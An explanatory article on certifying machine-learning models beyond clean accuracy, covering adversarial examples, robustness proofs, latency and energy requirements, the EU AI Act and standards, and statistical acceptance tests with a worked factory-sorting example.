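# Evaluating machine-learning models beyond accuracy: robustness, latency and energy use as certification criteria

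## What accuracy leaves out, and what certifying a model means

Evaluating a machine-learning model beyond accuracy means measuring, before anyone relies on it, how it behaves in conditions worse than those in the laboratory and how much time and energy it takes to run. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by engineers. Engineers give a training procedure many inputs together with the right answers, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often millions of them) until the outputs match. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Such models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answers they get right. But accuracy is a poor guide to how a model handles noisy or tampered inputs, how quickly it responds or how much power it uses, and anyone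 who has to approve a model for a car or an aircraft needs to know all of these.

### Clean accuracy and the assumption under it

Engineers set part of their labelled data aside before training starts. The training procedure never touches this held-out data, also called the test set. At the end they run the finished model on it and count the right answers. With $n$ test inputs $x_i$, right answers $y_i$ and a model $f$,

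$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(x_i) = y_i}{n}$$

"Clean" means that nobody has altered the inputs. A model that labels 9,836 of 10,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 98.36%, or a test error of 1.64%.

Testing a model on held-back data can reveal that it has merely memorised its training examples, but the score may not carry over to real use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, explains that the measured error approximates the true one if the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. A distribution is the range of possible inputs together with how often each occurs. Photographs of the same runway taken on clear summer days and on foggy winter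 mornings come from different distributions.

The condition can fail even when nobody adds noise to the images or attacks the model. The white paper describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Every leading model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop.

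Even where the assumption holds, an accuracy figure means little until it is converted into a failure rate in use. Delseny and colleagues give the example of an obstacle detector that errs once in a thousand images. In a city, with one obstacle a minute, it fails 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails once in a thousand hours. For a large passenger aircraft, regulation allows the loss of a function as critical as flight control no more than once in a billion hours. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so missing a pedestrian counts the same as braking hard for nobody.

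### Accurate and still unfit

Noise is the simplest problem that accuracy can miss. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images and had a test error of 1.64%. When they added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale where black and white are one unit apart, the network got 5% of them wrong, about three times its test error.

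Then they searched for changes to the same images that would mislead the network. An average change of 0.058 per pixel, about a fifth of the size of the noise, reduced its accuracy to zero. A noise test alone would have made the network look fairly robust.

An accuracy score does not measure how long a model takes to answer. A United Nations regulation of June 2020 lets cars with automated lane keeping drive at up to 60 km/h, or nearly 17 metres a second. If a vision model recognises a stationary lorry one second late at that speed, the car is nearly 17 metres closer to it, but the answer is still scored as correct.

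A model's power use can also make it unsuitable for a task, however accurate it is. A hypothetical survey drone with a 75 watt-hour battery that needs 150 watts to hover can stay up for 30 minutes. Running a vision model on a processor that draws another 50 watts cuts that to 22.5 minutes, which is too short for a 25-minute survey.

Moving a model from the computer where engineers tested it to the one where it will run can also cause problems. Delseny and colleagues note that the new computer may have too little memory or processing capacity, and that coarser arithmetic may change the stored parameters. Engineers often accept coarser arithmetic to save time and power, so the accuracy figure may have been measured on a slightly different model from the one in the product.

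Engineers divide a system's requirements into functional and non-functional properties. Functional properties define the task, such as telling cars from pedestrians. Non-functional properties, such as robustness, latency (the time to answer) and energy use, concern how well the model does the task or what resources it needs. The distinction depends partly on wording, since the requirement "detect obstacles within 100 milliseconds" makes latency part of the task. Non-functional properties can also be decisive. Delseny and colleagues mention a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft that is being considered because it takes up 3 Mb of memory, while the existing lookup tables need 2 Gb.

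A perturbation is any change to an input, random or deliberate, that should not change the right answer. Adding specks of noise to a picture of a 3 is a perturbation, but redrawing the 3 as an 8 is not, because the right answer changes. A robust model keeps giving the right answer under perturbations up to some size. The analyst chooses how to measure that size and where to set the limit. Delseny and colleagues state that no such measure is an intrinsic property of the world, and that a good one for images is very hard to design.

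### How adversarial examples came to light

People working on spam filters knew about deliberate perturbations well before anyone tried them on image networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a filter while keeping it readable.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned such tricks into a general procedure. Their realistic test case was a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because removing content tends to break a PDF. A linear detector multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the attacker can add the keyword that moves the total furthest towards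 "legitimate" until that keyword's count reaches its cap, then move to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough. The attacker needed little inside knowledge, because a substitute detector trained on only 100 files labelled by the real one worked nearly as well for planning the changes.

Neural networks at first looked much safer in these experiments because the attack was weak. It searched by following the slope of the model's output, which was nearly flat over wide regions in the neural networks, so the search stalled. The attack succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones. Testers of later defences would repeat the mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence of a robust model.

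Szegedy and colleagues found the phenomenon in image networks, also in 2013, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a label they chose. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the altered versions looked the same as the originals to a human eye, but the network labelled them all ostriches.

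The finding contradicted a common assumption that a model which does well on a picture will also do well on nearly identical ones. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as sitting in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture hardly ever hits. That would explain why the digit network tolerated noise but failed under a much smaller deliberate change. The pockets were not specific to one network, since 20.3% of the altered digits they built against a second, larger network also fooled the first, which had made no errors on the unaltered versions.

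Models are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns this weakness in the type of network that engineers most associate with images. Someone who chooses between models by accuracy alone can pick the wrong one. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. The one with higher accuracy on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so a buyer who expects attacks should choose the other.

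### Two things called certification

A buyer or regulator who needs more than accuracy may ask for a certified model, but "certified" has two very different meanings in this field.

In industry, certification means that a body that is neither the maker nor the buyer checks a product, process or service against stated requirements and confirms in writing that it meets them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, uses the word in this sense. The written confirmation, called a conformity certificate, covers a product as built and used and is based on tests, records and expert judgement. The law may require it before the product goes into service.

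Researchers who work on adversarial examples use "certified" for a piece of mathematics. They take a model $F$ and one particular input $x$, and prove that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x$$

No attack within the distance $r$, including any not yet invented, can change the model's answer on that input. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate. "Robustness proof" is a safer name, because "certificate" can suggest that someone has inspected a product or attested to something, and nobody has.

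The guarantee holds only for one input and one way of measuring distance. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixel values, so a proof about small pixel changes is unlikely to cover it. More importantly, the proof shows only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. Every input gets a proof, but the classifier is useless. They also show why a proof doesn't indicate that an input is genuine. If an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign until the model reads it as a speed limit, there may well be a valid proof that no further small change will alter that reading.

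A robustness proof can hold even when the model's answer is wrong. This does little harm in a laboratory, where testers have the right answers and can count only the inputs for which the model is both correct and provably stable. In use, nobody has the right answers. Cullen and colleagues fear that a firm with a "certifiably robust" model will then drop its other protections, and they call the result "security theater". They accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but object to how researchers present it. Their objection seems right, because a robustness proof is strong evidence for a narrow claim, and most of the danger comes from readers who mistake it for a conformity certificate. Nor does a conformity certificate mean that anyone has proved anything about how a product's model responds to altered inputs, unless the requirements called for such a proof.

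### Why software certification does not carry over

Aviation has certified software for decades, and applying its method to a trained model would require traceability. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works under DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code to a requirement that justifies it. For example, if a requirement said that a warning should sound below 500 feet, an auditor could find the comparison in the code, check the number, and look up the tests at 499 and 501 feet. A line of code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

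A trained model's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour is encoded in its parameters. No single parameter implements a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain". Vidot and colleagues describe the trained algorithm as a complex mathematical expression that does not trace to any functional requirement. An auditor therefore cannot use traceability to show that the implementation is complete or that it contains nothing unintended.

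Code coverage is much less useful for testing neural networks than for testing conventional software. It measures how much of the code and how many of its decisions the tests have exercised. Delseny and colleagues point out that nearly every input to a neural network runs the same code. A test with one photograph can therefore give coverage close to 100% and leave the tester with almost no idea of what the network will do with the next photograph.

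The requirements are also hard to write. The white paper's example is a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to the intention, but the dictionary defines it as "human", and a programmer can't work out from any of these words which patterns of pixels to look for. Engineers use machine learning for tasks like this, where they can't write the rule down.

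Delseny and colleagues propose treating the training data as part of the specification. This is probably unavoidable, and it gives an auditor something to examine. But the data must then be as correct and complete as a written requirement, and to be complete they have to represent the conditions of use. The specification, like the test score, therefore depends on the assumption that the data have the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use.

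The white paper distinguishes certification by process, where the developer shows that the work followed prescribed steps, from certification by property, where the developer shows that the finished product has certain properties. The two can be combined, and most existing standards rely mainly on process. Because requirements can no longer be traced through to code, certifiers have to rely more on measured properties of the trained model, though the white paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on a set of properties that would cover everything they need. Its own list of eight includes robustness but omits response time and energy use, because the paper doesn't cover how engineers implement a model in software and hardware, except to remark that predictable end-to-end response times are a concern.

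## What laws and standards require

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the main law that makes robustness compulsory. It covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for the systems it classes as high-risk, but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. By October 2026 they had finished only one of the standards the law relies on, and it covers how a company organises its work rather than how its models perform.

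### What Article 15 requires

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, include medical devices and lifts. An AI system in one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an independent body.

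In July 2026 the EU's Regulation 2026/1744 (2026) amended the Act so that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, although a system whose failure would endanger health or safety still does. The definition therefore excludes a camera that rejects scratched phone cases but covers one built into a lift to check its cables for broken strands. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and many factory inspection systems will meet the rules through that law.

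Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must state the system's accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use.

On robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so a provider could meet part of the duty without changing the model, for instance by adding a second sensor.

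The cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate attacks. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, and attempts to extract confidential information. Nolte, Rateike and Finck, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), relate these provisions to the distinction machine-learning researchers draw between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes in the data. In practice, a test with sensor noise is evidence for the robustness paragraph and a test with adversarial examples is evidence for the cybersecurity paragraph, so a provider that has run only one of them lacks evidence for the other paragraph.

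Other parts of the Act determine what an evaluator has to document. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could lower them. If a camera is known to perform badly in fog, for example, the instructions must include a warning. Annex IV also requires test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

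The Act does not specify the required levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms either. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no duties from those that require judgement in context, such as whether accuracy thresholds are suitable and robustness tests are thorough enough. It gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so providers take a large financial risk when they set their own thresholds.

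Article 15 does not mention response time. A provider may still have to test it under the general risk analysis in Article 9, because a surgical robot that stops too late is dangerous even if its vision is good.

Some AI products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of products with digital parts. For these products, complying with that law can count as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The preamble to the 2026 regulation limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a buyer should check whether the declaration deals with adversarial examples or only with matters such as passwords and software updates.

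### When the duties begin

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The preamble gives delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons.

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the readiness of supporting material such as standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will therefore begin even if no robustness standard exists by then.

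A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption. Retraining a model on new data could well count as such a change, since it can alter all the behaviour that earlier tests measured. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

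### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns legal requirements into specifications. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, develop these standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission guidance lists ten areas covered by the request, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

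Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if the review is favourable, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a system which complies with the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts the system, which has to show that it does not conform. Providers can demonstrate compliance in some other way, but they then have to make the whole case themselves.

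The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard lists these clause by clause. A company that complies with a quality-management standard gains no presumption that its model is robust.

The lack of a robustness standard could also force some manufacturers to hire outside assessors. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements, including robustness.

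### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025. The table combines entries from several official catalogues, including *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

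| Document | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for providers | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness, or transparency | Draft, with a German edition listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
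| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18287 | Environmental impact of AI systems | In development in July 2026 |

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard concerns the provider's procedures, which under the Act include testing procedures. An auditor can use it to check that a company has a process for robustness tests, but a compliant process can still produce a model that does badly in those tests.

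It is unclear which draft standard covers robustness. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute DIN gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list also titles it "Transparency". In August, work began on a separate accuracy part, which DIN lists as prEN 18229-4. Most likely, JTC 21 has divided the framework into smaller parts and one catalogue still shows the old title. None of these entries is for a part on robustness alone, so anyone citing "prEN 18229-2" as the robustness standard may need to check which version they mean.

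The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A provider can use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks, which is realistic given how often new attacks have broken defences that looked sound.

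Outsiders can learn little about how these standards are written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the tech industry dominates the committees and so writes the rules for its own products. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the group's complaint that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, that they publish no minutes, and that the Commission has failed to ensure a balance of interests. The *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), an earlier reply to the group's questions, defends the process by pointing to a code of conduct that binds every participant and includes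 transparency. That does not answer the complaint, because a code for participants gives outsiders no information. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The international robustness standards

Evaluators who need a robustness standard now can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, contains no requirements. It surveys the available assessment methods and groups them into statistical methods, which measure performance over a set of test inputs; formal methods, which prove a property mathematically; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement.

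Part 2, from 2023, is a full standard on formal methods and covers several properties an evaluator might try to prove. A robustness proof establishes stability. Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves when the input changes, and reachability concerns which outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

The series gives evaluators shared terms and a choice of methods, but it sets no pass mark, and complying with it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones only if those standards fit the law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, did not fit the Act's rules on quality management, and asked for a new standard.

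### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed practice for approving safety-critical software, and regulators are now extending it to machine learning. Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it makes aviation rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions the model has to handle, such as types of runway, camera angles and visibility. The applicant must then show that the data cover this domain and that the trained model is stable under small changes to its input and robust in adverse conditions. Engineers verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.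 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025.

Industry has worked on a matching standard through EUROCAE in Europe, as ED-324, and SAE International in the United States, as ARP6983. The first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It adds steps for the data and the training, after which the existing standards for airborne software and hardware apply to the finished model.

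The strictest timing requirements come from existing rules, such as those for aircraft software. DO-178C, the airborne software standard, requires developers to examine the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take to run. For multicore processors, EASA's guidance also requires evidence that each program has enough time to finish while all the others are running on the same chip.

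A worst-case limit is much stricter than a limit on tail latency. A vision model that runs 20 times a second on a ten-hour flight makes 720,000 runs. If it meets its deadline at the 99th percentile, up to 7,200 of those runs can be late. It helps that neural networks run the same code for nearly every input, which makes the amount of computation predictable. The uncertainty about run time comes mainly from the hardware, where programs compete for memory.

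### Energy reporting

The AI Act requires providers to report energy use for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. This duty does not cover an image classifier built for a single task, even if it is high-risk. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires only a description of the computing resources used for development and testing.

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty has applied since August 2025. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

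The requirement is weak in two respects. Providers have to give the documentation to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. The energy item also appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, which suggests that it means the energy used for training. A training figure leaves out the energy that the model uses for each request, which adds up if the model is popular.

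The Act sets no limit on energy use, but it provides for standards on energy-efficient development and requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether binding measures are necessary. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. That month the Ombudswoman closed an inquiry into the subject and urged the Commission to do more (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

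### Should standards contain numbers?

Article 9 already obliges every provider of a high-risk system to have a threshold. The dispute is over who should choose it.

The main reason to put numbers in the standards is the presumption of conformity. Suppose a standard only requires providers to choose and document a suitable threshold, and one provider picks a robust accuracy of 60% while another picks 95%. Both comply, so an authority that thinks 60% is too low has to prove it. A buyer who knows only that both products meet the standard can't tell which is more robust.

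The case against setting thresholds in a general standard is that the standard has to cover very different systems. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", so one document would cover both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. With Delseny and colleagues' obstacle detector, the same error rate meant far more frequent failures in a city than on a country road. Robustness thresholds are even harder to set, because a robustness percentage is meaningless without a perturbation bound, and there is no natural choice of bound for images. Attacks also improve, and standards take years to revise, so a threshold based on the attacks of 2027 might let a weak model pass in 2030.

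Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle questions of value, but that developers will settle them if standards leave them open. They propose standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected locally can judge the results. They were writing about concepts such as fairness, but how many tumours a scanner may miss is also a question of value. Numbers agreed in closed meetings are harder to trust given Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about industry dominance.

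Aviation rules set a maximum failure rate according to the consequence of the failure, such as once in a billion hours for flight control, and leave the applicant to work out what each component must achieve. Regulators could do the same for AI by setting failure limits for each product, while the general standards specify which attacks to test, which perturbation bounds to report and how many inputs to use. The provider with the 60% model would then at least have to publish a figure that buyers could compare with its competitor's 95%.

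## Turning a requirement into a claim that can be tested

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to set its own robustness thresholds. "The system is robust to noise" is useless as a threshold because no test result could contradict it. The provider needs a robustness claim, which states that a named model keeps a specified behaviour under specified conditions, as judged by a specified criterion. The provider also needs enough test data to decide whether the claim holds.

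### The parts of a robustness claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Such a claim has six parts when written out in full.

The first step in writing a testable claim is to specify whether it covers the model alone or the whole system, which includes the camera, the software that crops the picture, the model, and whatever acts on the model's output. If the cropping software cuts off the edge of a machine part, even a robust model will miss a crack there. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that evidence about a model can't by itself establish that the deployed system is robust.

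The claim should next specify the operating conditions, such as the type of camera, the lighting and the kinds of part. It should also list the conditions it does not cover.

The claim must also specify the type and size of the perturbation, because a result for noise at one strength does not carry over to stronger noise, or to blur or fog. If the perturbation is deliberate, the claim also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and to be able to change.

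The metric is the quantity the testers calculate, such as the share of correct answers, and the acceptance criterion is the number it has to reach. The last part is the confidence level. Testers see only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, so they have to decide how much risk to accept of passing a bad model because the sample happened to be easy.

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to settle all this before they choose a test. A laboratory that owns a noise-testing tool will be tempted to test for noise, even if the factory's problem is oil on the lens.

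### What auditors say they need

The advice comes from a study of what a robustness audit should cover. Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them, such as checking the test data for errors and reassessing a system after important changes. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate their agreement with each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 71.88% of respondents supported even the least popular requirement. Comments from two respondents led to a 44th, unrated requirement on components from outside suppliers.

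The list is a useful reminder of what to check, but the survey is weak evidence that it improves audits. Only 8.31% of the people invited replied. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. It is also easy to agree that auditors should check data quality. Nobody has yet used the full list in a real audit, so it is unknown whether it helps auditors find more faults, or whether two auditors using it would reach the same verdict.

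The requirements also leave open how high a threshold should be and how much data it takes to show that a model meets it.

### A defined application, a minimum and a random sample

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticized the draft EU AI Act, then under negotiation, for demanding a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They want certification to be based on a defined application distribution, minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent random samples.

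Because nobody can write down the probability of every picture a camera might take, Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of how to draw random examples, one at a time, from the intended use. The description has to be clear enough for informed outsiders to understand it the same way.

Without such a description, two careful testers can get different results for the same model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. If the contract requires 90%, the model passes only the first test. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

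The inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA has built the proposal into its audits. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a random sample from production, the system could score 80% while getting every red part wrong. A sample with equal numbers of each colour would expose this, but would overrepresent red parts compared with production. Either sample can be right for a given purpose, as long as the report states which one the testers used.

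The minimum performance should come from a risk analysis, much as aviation's failure limits depend on the consequences of a failure.

The test samples must be new to the model and its makers. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw them after training, and they count even an engineer's knowledge of the test images as a leak. This rules out a fixed official test set for certification, because developers would find ways to fit their models to it once sales depended on it.

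The proposal is convincing for ordinary use and for noise, because another laboratory could repeat the test and expect a similar figure. It is also expensive, since every new assessment needs fresh, labelled data. Nessler and colleagues think many applications can't avoid this cost. They acknowledge that random sampling does not measure the risk from attackers, whose inputs usually lie outside the application distribution. Testers can still draw images at random and attack each one, but the result applies only to the attacks they tried.

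There is little independent evidence of how well such schemes work in practice. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells these audits. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that outside auditors can't use the company's catalogue because it is not public. A later statistical scheme, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), produces a clear pass or fail, but it is a proof of concept and has not yet been tried on a deployed system.

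### An invented example: sorting machine parts

In this invented example, a factory uses a camera and a machine-learning model to sort machine parts into sound and cracked. The testers have 10,000 labelled images that were not used in training, and the model classifies 9,600 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%.

That figure depends heavily on how the testers chose the images. If 4% of the parts were cracked and the images were a random sample of production, a model that classified every part as sound would also score 96%. The testers therefore choose "sound" or "cracked" with equal probability for each image, then photograph a random part of that kind, so about half the images show cracks.

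The factory will accept the model only if it meets four criteria:

| Property | Object under test | Conditions | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | Model | Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, where black and white are one unit apart | At least 90% accuracy |
| Robustness to attack | Model | An attacker who knows the model can change each pixel by up to 4 of the 255 steps between black and white | At least 60% robust accuracy |
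| Latency | Whole system | Normal speed of the production line | 99% of answers within 50 milliseconds |
| Energy use | Whole computer, measured at the socket | Normal speed of the production line | At most 2 joules per image |

The factory requires 95% confidence for both accuracy criteria. It also wants separate figures for sound and cracked parts, because a model that recognises every sound part but misses one crack in five could still reach 90% overall.

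### Why 91% may not show 90%

Suppose the testers add the stated noise to 1,000 of the images, and the model gets 910 right. The score of 91% is above the criterion, but another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different score. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would get 910 or more right in about 16% of such tests.

The testers need a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true accuracy is unlikely to be below. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives a formula known as the Wilson method. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of images, the one-sided lower bound is

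$$L = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.645$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.91$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 0.894, or 89.4%. The test has not shown that the model reaches 90%. It has not shown that the model falls short either, so the sensible response is to plan a larger test.

If the testers use all 10,000 images and the model gets 9,100 right, the score is again 91%, but the bound rises to about 90.5% and the model passes. Schweighofer and colleagues give a smaller example with the same 90% minimum, in which 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough to pass but 188 out of 200 are, although both scores are 94%.

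The 95% describes the procedure. If testers repeat it many times, the bound will be above the true accuracy in about 5% of tests, so a model below the criterion has at most about a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a model which passes is 95% likely to meet the criterion, because that probability also depends on what share of the submitted models fall below it.

A small test can also fail good models. To pass on 1,000 images, a model needs at least 916 right answers, and one with a true accuracy of 91% achieves this only about 27% of the time. On 10,000 images the pass mark is 9,050, and the same model passes about 96% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls this chance of passing "availability" and shows how to calculate it before a test. The necessary sample grows faster as a model's true performance gets closer to the criterion, so a provider that wants to keep the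 test small should build a model that exceeds the criterion by a comfortable margin.

### Showing that failures are rare

When a failure is so serious that the criterion allows hardly any, testers often run a zero-failure test, in which the model must get every trial right. Engineers have long used such tests to demonstrate the reliability of mechanical and electrical parts.

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. The chance that one trial succeeds is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, a model that fails at rate $p$ must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through:

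$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.01% they need 29,956. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 300 and 30,000.

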